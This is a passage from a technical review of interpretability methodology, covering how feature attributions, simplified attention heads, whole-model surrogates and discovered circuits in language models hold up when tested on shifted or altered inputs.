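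Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, control this with a setting σ that keeps test inputs close to the original. Each changed feature makes an input less likely by a factor of e^σ. For linear explanations that use k features and match the model exactly on the original input, they prove that

error among matching inputs ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × average error

At σ = 2, each feature has about a 12% chance of flipping. The factor for four features is then about 1.7, so if the average error is 2%, the error among the matching applicants can be at most 3.3%. A fidelity figure for a local explanation therefore means little unless the width of the neighbourhood is also reported.

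### The dispute over unnatural inputs

Many of LIME's altered copies are inputs that the model would never receive in use. The same is true of many inputs created by SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the input's features. SHAP adds the features one at a time and credits each feature with its average effect on the output over all possible orders. A model can't run on a partial input, so SHAP fills in the features not yet added, usually with values from other, randomly chosen inputs.

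This splicing ignores which features go together. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, discuss a related method that shuffles one feature across all inputs. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, the shuffled data contain as many pregnant men as pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives retired children as another example.

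A model has learned nothing about such cases, so its outputs there are guesses. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten features whose importance they knew. When two were strongly correlated, shuffling made random forests and neural networks appear to rely on them more than on three others that were equally important. Shuffling still ranked the features correctly for linear models, because they extrapolate in a straight line and the true relationship was linear.

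Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, argue for staying on the data manifold, the set of feature combinations that really occur. Their version of SHAP fills in missing features with values that plausibly go with the known ones. They tested it on artificial data with 20 features, which in normal cases all lie near 0 or all lie near 1. In the outliers, the first five features take the opposite value from the rest. An outlier detector made no mistakes on these data, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest values to those five features. When missing features were instead spliced in from other cases, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Frye and colleagues' version failed far less often. Splicing itself creates what look like outliers, because it can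 combine a normal "0" case with a normal "1" case.

Natural inputs have a weakness of their own, and Li and colleagues illustrate both sides with one small model:

f = x₁ − βx₁x₂²

In the real data x₂ is always 0, so the model returns x₁. If β = 10, fitting a linear formula to random points around zero gives −9x₁, which has the wrong sign on every real input except zero. Fitting it to real inputs gives x₁, the right answer. But if there is also a third feature, x₃, which the model ignores and which always equals x₁ in the real data, then the formulas x₁, x₃ and 2x₃ − x₁ all predict the model's output perfectly on real inputs. We can tell which feature the model uses only from an input on which x₁ and x₃ differ, and the real data contain none.

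Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict mortality without using body mass index. On-manifold SHAP values still gave that feature some of the credit, because it is correlated with features the model does use. This would mislead a rejected loan applicant. Chen and colleagues ranked loan applicants' features by each version and set the top features to their averages, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the spliced version's ranking. But in a search for genes that affect a drug response, where the model is only a way to learn about biology, the on-manifold version found more of the true causes.

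However, the loan result doesn't answer Hooker and Mentch's objection, because Chen and colleagues used a logistic regression. That model is linear in its features and behaves predictably away from the data, but a neural network may not.

In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether people earn more than $50,000, then trained a second version to depend less on a person's sex. The two gave the same answer for 98.5% of people. The spliced SHAP value for sex was zero in the second version, while the on-manifold values were similar in both. Frye and colleagues count this against splicing, since the two models treat people almost identically. But on-manifold values are the same for any two models that agree on the real data, so they can't show how those models differ on unfamiliar inputs. A developer can also exploit the mismatch between natural and unnatural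 inputs to mislead auditors.

Sometimes the remedy is to add unnatural inputs. Scientists often average the size of SHAP values over real inputs and discard the features with low averages. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a model that clearly depends on a feature whose spliced SHAP value is zero on every real input, because the model's outputs on spliced inputs cancel the feature's effect. They also prove that a feature can be safely discarded if its SHAP value is zero on all spliced inputs as well. Shuffling each column of the data separately gives a sample of these inputs.

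The dispute is still open. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) observes that the most common software uses splicing, while *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the on-manifold version standard. The on-manifold version is also harder to use in practice, because researchers usually don't know which values plausibly go together. They have to estimate this, often with a second model whose errors carry over into the explanation.

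It seems best to choose test inputs based on what is being claimed. Someone who claims to predict the model's behavior on ordinary inputs should test that claim on ordinary inputs. To test a claim that the model relies on a feature, they need inputs in which that feature changes but the features that usually change with it do not, and they should report that result separately.

Pairs of similar real inputs are a useful compromise between artificial edits and distant inputs. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) test language models' explanations of their own answers on pairs of real records, such as two patients, that differ in at most two features. They warn that changing one feature at a time misses interactions, and that random edits can produce medically inconsistent patients. Inputs that are too distant don't test the explanation. For example, a model's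 explanation that a hummingbird outweighs a pea doesn't help anyone predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill. However, real pairs can't separate the effects of two features that always occur together.

### Tests that delete part of the input

Scores such as comprehensiveness and sufficiency also rely on unnatural inputs, because they delete parts of a text. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much such inputs can matter for images. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with an average colour, a classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A classifier trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there. The original classifier failed mainly because the images were unlike its training data.

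Their alternative, ROAR (remove and retrain), deletes the pixels that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model and measures how far accuracy falls. The basic explanation methods they tried did no better than a random ranking. But the new model may learn to use pixels that the original model did not use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still considers ROAR one of the more defensible tests, but *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) warns against ranking methods by ROAR scores alone.

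In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) worry instead that the model never learned to handle texts with missing words. Its output on them therefore depends partly on its random starting weights, which people don't expect an explanation to reflect. They don't find the drop in confidence itself puzzling, since for a given trained model it is clear that confidence drops because the words are gone.

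Hase and colleagues' solution is to add randomly damaged texts to the training data. This lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets and improved robustness to damaged texts by up to 22.9 points. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, it also lowered the comprehensiveness of explanations found by random search from 55.8 to 31.6 points. They say the score was higher before because unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words whose removal destroys the model's confidence. The solution only helps developers who can train the target model this way from the start. Retraining a model already in use would replace the model that people want explained.

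The same dispute applies to ablations and other experiments inside networks. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) divides departures from a network's normal states into harmless ones and "pernicious" ones, which activate hidden pathways, but offers no general way to tell them apart. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason.

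### Write down the domain before testing

Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by writing down, before they run any test, which inputs the explanation is supposed to cover. For the film-review rule, the steps might be:

1. State the claim. "The rule predicts the model's labels on next year's reviews" needs different inputs from "the model relies on adjectives".
2. Describe the source well enough for someone else to draw inputs from it, including the site, dates, languages, lengths and any filtering.
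3. List the shifts to expect in use. Give each one a range (for example, reviews of up to 2,000 words), an estimate of how common it will be, and its own test set.
4. For a local explanation, state how to generate neighbours, how wide the neighbourhood is and how many real inputs fall inside it.
5. For unnatural inputs, state what replaces the missing parts and which claim the test serves. Keep the scores apart from those on natural inputs.
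6. Choose the score, the pass mark and the number of inputs for each set. Keep a final test set that plays no part in choosing the explanation.
7. Name the inputs that the explanation does not cover, such as reviews in other languages, and say how a user can recognise them.

Researchers may have good reasons to change the list of inputs later, but they should report the change and the earlier results. Dropping a test set because the explanation failed on it is another way of picking the best of many scores.

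## Test simplified versions of a model on shifted data

Researchers often study a network by discarding most of the detail in one part of it and looking at what remains. For example, they may plot the two or three directions in which a layer's signals vary most, see a neat pattern, and conclude that the layer works by that pattern. They can test this conclusion by making the network run on the simplified signals:

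1. Choose a part of the network and a way to simplify it. If the simplification needs data, fit it on the discovery sample.
2. Put the simplified part back and leave the rest of the network unchanged.
3. Run the original and the simplified network on fresh inputs from the same source and on each planned shift. Keep the sets as similar as possible in other ways, such as length.
4. Compare the two networks' outputs with each other and, separately, with the right answers.

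### A network that matches brackets

Friedman and colleagues started this line of experiments by training small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on strings of brackets such as ([]{}). The strings had 20 types of brackets and up to 10 levels of nesting. The networks had to predict the next symbol, and the score counted only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their matching opening brackets. To get these right, a network has to find the most recent bracket still open and close it with the same type.

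Each network had two layers with one attention head each. An attention head compares a vector for the current position, the query, with a vector for each position so far, the key. It then takes most of its information from the positions whose keys score highest. The trained networks resembled a solution other researchers designed by hand, in which the first layer computes each position's nesting depth and the second looks for the most recent opening bracket at the matching depth.

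Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's head in three ways:

- **Low-rank projection.** They collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and used singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions that account for most of the variation. They kept the leading few of the 32 dimensions and dropped the rest.
- **Clustering.** They sorted the keys and the queries into groups and replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
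- **One-hot attention.** They gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position, whereas a normal head spreads some over the others. This requires no data.

They used four main test sets of 20,000 strings each:

| Test set | What is new | Accuracy of the original network |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The bracket types, but not the pattern of opening and closing | 100% |
| Unseen structures, up to 32 symbols | The pattern | Nearly 100% |
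| Unseen structures, over 32 symbols | The pattern | Nearly 100% |
| Unseen depth | Nesting beyond 10 levels | About 75% |

With only four dimensions left, the simplified network matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of cases with seen structures. On unseen structures, the original still got almost everything right, but the simplified network often disagreed with it. Clustering gave similar results. Anyone relying on either simplification would have underestimated how well the original network generalises.

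One-hot attention erred in the opposite direction: it was slightly more accurate than the original on unseen depth. It matched the original closely on every other set. A researcher who tested it only on new structures would have concluded that it stays faithful to the original on shifted data, and would then have overestimated the network's accuracy on deeper strings.

The mistakes give some idea of what the projection loses. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. At shallower depths, both networks made the same kind of mistake, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. The keys and queries prominently encode whether a depth is odd or even. The projection preserves this coarse distinction but blurs finer ones, such as the difference between depths 10 and 12.

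However, a new string from the training source almost always has an unseen structure, because a string of 30 brackets can have more than nine million structures. Friedman and colleagues also tested such strings, and the results were nearly identical to those on the longer unseen structures. The seen structures, none longer than 30 symbols, were an unusually easy sample. A random sample from the training source would therefore have revealed the failure on unseen structures, so only the depth result is clearly a generalisation gap.

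### Computer code

The team then trained larger networks, with four layers of four heads each, to predict the next character in about 200,000 Java functions whose brackets were nested at most three deep. The test sets contained other Java functions, Java functions with deeper nesting, and functions in JavaScript, PHP and Go. Friedman and colleagues applied the SVD projection to one head at a time and measured agreement on the characters the original network predicted correctly.

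Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on other languages. The gap was larger for predictions that depend on an exact match with earlier text, such as closing brackets and repeated names, than for spaces and Java keywords. One head stood out because keeping 16 of its 64 dimensions left only 75% agreement on repeated names in Java and as little as 61% in unseen languages. This head appears to be part of an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. An ordinary test on Java would have shown that this simplification was poor but understated how poor, and an average over all 16 heads would have largely hidden the problem.

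Deeper nesting in Java produced no visible gap overall. Friedman and colleagues suggest that in real code, unlike in the artificial strings, the surrounding text often shows which bracket comes next. Their results for closing brackets alone support this. Agreement fell at greater depths, and the gap grew somewhat when they assigned bracket types at random from a larger set.

The gap does not always appear. In another experiment, networks translated instructions such as "turn thrice" into sequences of commands. The simplified versions showed no visible gap on new phrases with the verb "jump", which appeared in training only on its own. They showed a small but consistent gap on sequences longer than those in training.

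### Why a simplification fails on new inputs

Friedman and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the sample was too narrow. SVD finds the directions along which its input varies, and no training string was nested more than 10 deep. If the network uses other directions to distinguish greater depths, the projection will probably drop them.

The other explanation is that some important features are only weakly represented. Suppose a head gives an open bracket 4 points if its depth is odd or even as required, and 1 more point if the depth is exactly right. A simplification that keeps only the 4-point signal still picks the right bracket when only one open bracket in the string passes the odd-or-even test. If two pass, the simplified head scores them equally, while the full head still scores the right one a point higher.

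*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of weak representation. A simple network learned to report two features of its input, one easy to compute and one hard, and got both right on every held-out input. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the leading directions shows clear clusters for the easy feature and no obvious trace of the hard one. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so a feature's share of the variance partly reflects the order of learning. The original study, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), suggests that this bias could explain why simplified models generalise worse. Lampinen is also an author of the bracket study.

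Refitting the projection on a sample that includes deeper strings could separate the two explanations. If the original sample was too narrow, refitting should close the gap without extra dimensions. If the feature is weak even in the new sample, the refitted projection will drop it again, and only more dimensions will help. Friedman and colleagues expect refitting to help in some cases, especially for clustering, but don't say how much.

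Neither explanation covers one-hot attention, which isn't fitted to any data and leaves the keys and queries intact. The likely cause here is the way a normal head divides its attention. If the scores of n positions differ by at most δ, the top position's share of the attention satisfies

top share ≤ 1 / (1 + (n − 1) × e^(−δ))

With δ = 5, the largest share of attention can reach 91% among 16 positions but only 23% among 500. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the scores in a transformer with a finite vocabulary are bounded, so its attention must spread out as inputs grow. This fits what Friedman and colleagues saw in the deeper strings, where the original network sometimes gave the right bracket the highest score but still made a mistake, apparently because too much attention went to other positions. One-hot attention removes this weakness, so the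 simplified model matches brackets better than the original network and therefore describes it less accurately.

### Evidence from larger models

Friedman and colleagues studied small networks and simplified one component at a time. They warn that simplifying a whole circuit at once might produce larger gaps. No one seems to have directly replicated this work on a large language model, but several later studies come close.

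Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replaced many attention heads at once with short Python programs. A language model wrote the programs to predict, from the text alone, where a head in another model will attend. The researchers fitted the programs on simple stories and inserted them into GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3B, starting with the best-fitting ones. Replacing 30 to 40% of the heads did not significantly lower the models' scores on six question-answering benchmarks, even though the questions are quite unlike the stories.

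On the benchmarks, replacing heads with programs gave nearly the same results as deleting them until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama had been replaced or deleted. The results below those levels are therefore weak evidence that the explanations hold under shift. Hayes and colleagues think many of the best-fitting programs describe heads that contribute little. The programs did capture something that the benchmarks missed at low levels of replacement, because on the stories they disrupted GPT-2 and Llama-3B less than deletion did at every level tested. The benchmarks also measured whether the altered model was right, not whether it gave the same answer as the original.

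*Loki* (2024) examined 11 language models on three collections of English text and found that their keys consistently occupy fewer dimensions than are available. This makes low-rank simplification look attractive at scale, but the finding is about variance, and the hard feature in the experiment described by Lampinen and colleagues would be easy to miss in such an analysis.

Work on compressing models gives indirect evidence about narrow samples, because engineers also fit their simplified models on a small sample, called calibration data. In *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation*, He, Yin and colleagues (2025) compressed two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When they used one common method on the smaller model, it scored 35.9 on mathematics after calibration on Wikipedia text and 42.4 after calibration on mathematics questions. Its programming score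 was 34.0 with Wikipedia text and 42.9 with questions about code.

Tenison, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2026), in *RACE*, found a weaker effect with a method closer to the SVD projection, which removes dimensions from queries and keys. Calibrating on data from the test task improved results by at most 5.4% over calibrating on general web text. The choice of sample therefore matters in larger models too, but how much depends on the method. Both teams measured task scores, and a compressed model can match the original's score while getting different questions right.

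### Surrogates for a whole model

A surrogate replaces the entire network, so researchers can run it by itself on shifted inputs. *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) presented an early example, an algorithm called TREPAN. It imitates a network with a decision tree, a branching series of questions about the input that ends in a prediction.

An ordinary decision tree runs short of data towards the tips, because every question divides the remaining examples. TREPAN avoids this by generating new inputs that fit the answers so far and asking the network to label them. It considers at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each question. To decide which branch to extend next, it uses

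priority = share of inputs that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity there)

If 10% of inputs reach a branch and its fidelity is 0.5, its priority is 0.05. It comes before a branch with a fidelity of 0.9 that 40% of inputs reach, which has a priority of 0.04.

On four datasets, trees with at most 15 questions agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test examples. Craven and Shavlik used artificial inputs to build the trees but tested them only on ordinary held-out examples, so the result doesn't show how the trees behave under shift.

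Some models can have an exact surrogate. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), any random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, can be turned into a single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input. Such a tree has no generalisation gap. However, even checking whether a given tree matches a forest on every input is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

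Artificial inputs can separate features that always go together in real data. In an example from *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020), x₁ and x₂ are always equal. The model outputs yes if x₂ is at least zero, while the surrogate outputs yes if x₁ is at least zero. If the two features become independent, and each is positive half the time, agreement falls from 100% to 50%. TREPAN draws each feature separately when it generates inputs, so its inputs can include cases where the two features differ.

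Neural networks trained to imitate other networks can make the same mistake. In *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?*, Wu, Lubana and colleagues (2023) used images with up to three clues to the right label: a photographed object, a picture of clothing, and the position of a patch of noise. They trained "student" networks to match a "teacher" network's outputs. If the clothing and the noise patch went together in the student's images, the student could learn to rely on the clothing even when the teacher's training images had contained no such clue. Training students to also match the teacher's sensitivity to small changes in the input reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

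Lakkaraju and colleagues try to prevent such mistakes with a method called ROPE. Instead of choosing the surrogate E that best matches the model B on the data, ROPE looks for the one that minimises

average over inputs x of [ largest disagreement between E(x + δ) and B(x + δ) ]

where δ can be any change from an allowed set, typically small changes to a few features. In the example, lowering x₁ from just above zero to just below it changes the surrogate's answer but not the model's, so the wrong surrogate gets a penalty. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that if this average is at most ε, the surrogate predicts the effect of changing any one feature (by an allowed amount) to within 2ε on average. The reason is simple: the surrogate can be off by ε before the change and by ε after it.

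They tested ROPE on three datasets, each covering people from two places. For example, they built explanations of a neural network's bail risk predictions using defendants from one American state and tested them on defendants from another. MUSE, one of the methods they compared, produces sets of rules.

| Explanation of the bail model | Fidelity in the first state | Fidelity in the second state |
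|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| SHAP | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| MUSE | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| ROPE, several sets of rules | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Across the three datasets, fidelity fell by 12 to 23% for the older methods and by 0 to 7% for ROPE. But a small drop doesn't guarantee a good explanation. ROPE's single linear model lost only 0.02 in fidelity on the bail data, yet it was still less faithful in the second state than LIME or SHAP. ROPE with several sets of rules was more faithful in both states.

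Part of each drop may also come from overfitting, because Lakkaraju and colleagues measured fidelity in the first state on the same defendants they used to build the explanations. A third set, with new defendants from the first state, would have separated the sampling gap from the generalisation gap.

Another of their tests comes closer to measuring mechanistic faithfulness. They explained a simple linear model, so they could compare its coefficients with those of each explanation. The distance between the coefficients was 2.7 for ROPE, 4.3 for SHAP and 4.4 for LIME. This suggests that training an explanation for shifts can also help identify the features a model uses, at least when the model is as simple as the explanation.

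### Matching the model and matching the task

A surrogate can agree with the model, with the right answers, with both or with neither. *Faithful to What?*, the study of Californian house prices, measured both kinds of agreement. The training data came from the middle incomes only:

| Homes | Fidelity of the surrogate to the network | Network's error on actual prices | Surrogate's error on actual prices |
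|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | About 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest tenth | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest tenth | About 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The surrogate matched the network's predictions as closely in the highest-income tenth as in the middle. In the middle it predicted prices much worse than the network did, but in the highest-income tenth it predicted them better. The network was much less accurate there, which couldn't be seen from the surrogate's fidelity. The surrogate's lower error doesn't make it a better explanation, because it avoids some of the network's mistakes that a user would want an explanation to predict, as one-hot attention does on deep brackets.

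The drop in fidelity in the lowest-income tenth is harder to interpret. The study takes it as a sign that the network behaves in a very nonlinear way there. But its fidelity score is

fidelity = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (variance of the network's outputs)

and both parts can change between groups. If the average squared disagreement is 0.1, fidelity is 0.67 when the outputs have a variance of 0.3, but only 0.29 when the variance is 0.14. The surrogate could therefore be just as close to the network as before and still get a much lower score, simply because the network's predictions for poorer areas are more alike. Reporting the disagreement itself would settle this.

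In the same study, a linear surrogate for a network that predicts medical insurance costs had a fidelity of 0.92. The network scored 0.87 at predicting the actual costs and the surrogate scored 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect. An ordinary linear model trained directly on the costs scored 0.78, better than the surrogate.

There is a limit to how far the two kinds of agreement can come apart. For errors measured as root mean squares, like those in the housing table,

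| surrogate's error − network's error | ≤ disagreement between surrogate and network

A surrogate whose predictions are very close to the network's must be about as accurate on the same inputs, though either could be the more accurate. But two equally accurate models can still predict different prices for every home, for instance if one's predictions are too high wherever the other's are too low.

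## Test circuits on other versions of the same task

Circuits need the same kind of test as simplified models do, because researchers usually find a circuit with prompts written from one template. If the model still answers correctly when the wording changes, it may be using the same circuit, the same parts in a different way, or other parts.

### How a search turns prompts into a circuit

Most searches start with pairs of prompts. In the indirect-object task (IOI), the clean prompt might be "When Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to". The corrupted prompt has a third name in place of the second "Tom", so it no longer shows which of the first two people is the receiver. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt but overwrites the signal on one connection with its value from the corrupted prompt. The drop in performance is that connection's score:

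score = logit difference on the clean prompt − logit difference with the connection overwritten

Scoring every connection this way is slow, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and a model with 8 billion parameters has about a million. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each score by multiplying the change in a signal by the gradient, which is how strongly the result responds to a tiny change in that signal. The estimate is accurate only if the response is close to linear, so a refinement called EAP-IG (for integrated gradients) averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts. The search algorithm ACDC instead goes through the connections one by one and deletes those whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold.

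With EAP and EAP-IG, the researcher averages each connection's score over the whole dataset and keeps the highest-scoring connections, for example the top 5%. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that this treats every prompt as if the model used the same computation for it. Suppose a model uses connection A for half the prompts and connection B for the other half, and each connection scores 1 when the model uses it and 0 otherwise. Both average 0.5. If most other connections average close to zero, the search keeps A and B and returns them as one circuit. If the model uses B on only 2% of the prompts, B averages 0.02 and the search discards it. In both cases, the researcher gets a single circuit and no sign that the model has two methods.

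### One circuit for two tasks

Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing tasks on purpose. One task was addition, such as "10 + 50 =". The other was entity binding, in which a prompt lists objects in labelled boxes and asks what one of the boxes contains. They used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 600 prompts per search, kept 5% of the connections and measured the circuit faithfulness score, where 1 matches the full model:

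| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is almost useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's connections also appear in the single-task circuits: 28% are in both, 15% only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, while 2% are in neither. Somebody who saw only the mixed circuit and its scores could easily take it for one mechanism.

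The result held for all ten pairs of tasks that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG in three models. Every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks, while single-task circuits scored below 0.30 on the other task in 13 of 20 cases. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit matched a dedicated IOI circuit on IOI once IOI prompts made up 40% of the dataset. But a circuit found on a mixed dataset doesn't always work on both tasks. With plain EAP, the circuit found on addition and entity binding scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on entity binding.

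### Changing the prompts within a task

Researchers rarely mix two tasks by accident, so it matters more whether a model can use several mechanisms for one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and continuing a repeated list of names. In IOI, for instance, they used three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. For pairs of variants that differ in one respect, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other.

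A circuit counted as failing to transfer if it scored lower than the circuit found on the target variant by more than a noise floor. To set the floor, the researchers drew two random resamples of a variant's 200 test prompts, scored the same circuit on both and recorded the difference. They did this 2,000 times and set the floor at the difference that only 5% of the repeats exceeded, typically about 5.6 percentage points.

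| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated lists | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for about three quarters of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Circuits for addition and repeated lists transferred much better. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar contrast in small Qwen3 models, with strong transfer between two mathematics tasks and limited transfer between parsing tasks.

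The largest failures came from changing the position of the object being asked about. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with eight objects in eight boxes, the circuit found on questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on eighth-object questions scored 0.93 on them. In their text, Rai and colleagues describe this as one circuit falling from 0.93 to 0.27, but in their full results the first-object circuit scores 0.80 on its own prompts. Overlap, the share of connections in either circuit that appear in both, was 0.60–0.76 for neighbouring positions and 0.41 for the first and eighth.

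The seven pairs with no transfer are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Three of them, one in each model, came from switching between names and letter labels in IOI. In GPT-2 small, the names circuit scored 0.56 on letters, compared with 0.83 for the letters circuit. On names, the letters circuit scored 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the names circuit. One entity-binding pair is less clear, because the smaller of its two shortfalls was 5.9 points, just above the floor of 5.3.

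One-way transfers are harder to interpret. Rai and colleagues suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. A one-way transfer can also occur because the search found a poor circuit for one version of the task. In Qwen, the circuit for two-object lists separated by commas scored 1.07 on lists separated by periods, but the periods circuit scored only 0.53 on lists separated by commas, where the commas circuit scored 1.10. It seems unlikely that Qwen uses a different mechanism for periods. The periods circuit was probably a poor one, since it scored only 0.45 on its own prompts.

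The criterion also has no upper limit. The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on first-object questions, which counts as a successful transfer even though a score of 1 would match the model. Measuring the distance from 1 in both directions would turn some of these successes into failures.

### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues address this by grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores the connections on each prompt separately, selects those that account for 99% of the total score, and groups prompts whose selected connections are similar. An ordinary search then finds one circuit per group. The method doesn't use labels for a prompt's task or variant.

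When the prompts came from a mixture of tasks, sorting produced groups that each contained prompts from a single task, in all three models. Sorting worked less well within a task. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer, 87 to 100% of the prompts ended up in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The resulting circuits clearly separated the two variants in four of the seven pairs, and circuits from random groups separated them in two. For the other 129 pairs, sorting was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random.

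The researchers also gave the method the number of variants. Without that number, it typically split two or three variants into ten groups, and someone studying a new task wouldn't know how many variants there were. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses about where the mechanisms differ.

### A circuit that succeeds where its algorithm should fail

In other cases, the components carry over to new prompts, but the explanation of what they do does not. "Interpretability in the Wild" describes the 26-head IOI circuit as a simple algorithm that finds all the names, drops any that occur twice, and outputs the one that remains. In this account, some heads detect that "Tom" is repeated, others use this to steer attention away from "Tom", and the last group copies the remaining name to the output.

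Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote prompts on which this algorithm should fail. Suppose the example becomes "When Anna and Tom sat down, Anna smiled. Tom passed the salt to". Both names now occur twice, so dropping the repeated names leaves nothing to output. Adding another sentence about Anna gives her three mentions. GPT-2 small still prefers the right name on such prompts, but the published circuit prefers it even more strongly:

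| Mentions of the right name | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (the original task) | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit succeeds here because of the ablation. The circuit includes the paths from the second "Tom" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Anna", because the original prompts didn't have one. The test replaces the signals on all paths outside the circuit with averages. The heads can then detect only that "Tom" is repeated, which points the circuit to "Anna" every time. In the intact model, one of the heads that steer attention away from repeated names attends about equally to the second "Tom" and the second "Anna".

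Nainani and colleagues then repeated the original search on the new prompts and found only the same 26 heads. The new circuits contained all 110 original connections plus 10 for the second "Anna" and another 10 for the third. Their faithfulness was just under 0.8, much closer to 1 than before.

The list of heads still holds, but the algorithm needs revision. The model registers both names as repeated, so something else must decide between them. The order of the names matters, since the model does better when the right name comes first, and one early head mostly attends to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the mechanism to future work. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair for its components, but the original circuit was bad at predicting how strongly the model prefers the right name.

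Nainani and colleagues found an overlap of 0.92 between the original circuit and the one for two mentions. Rai and colleagues made almost the same change to the prompts in GPT-2 small, but their automated search found circuits that overlapped by at most 0.57. When they ran the search on two separate halves of the same set of prompts, the circuits overlapped by only 0.58, so low overlap may come more from the search than from the new wording.

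### How much circuits vary by chance

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the prompts in three ways and searched for circuits again each time:

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
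|---|---|---|
| Random resample of the same prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New datasets of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrases | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling the prompts changes circuits more than paraphrasing them does. This kind of resampling draws prompts with replacement, so it repeats some and leaves out about 37% of them, which makes the resample behave like a smaller dataset. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the researchers didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the tasks.

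Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues calculated the scores exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts in GPT-2 small was often about half the average score. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

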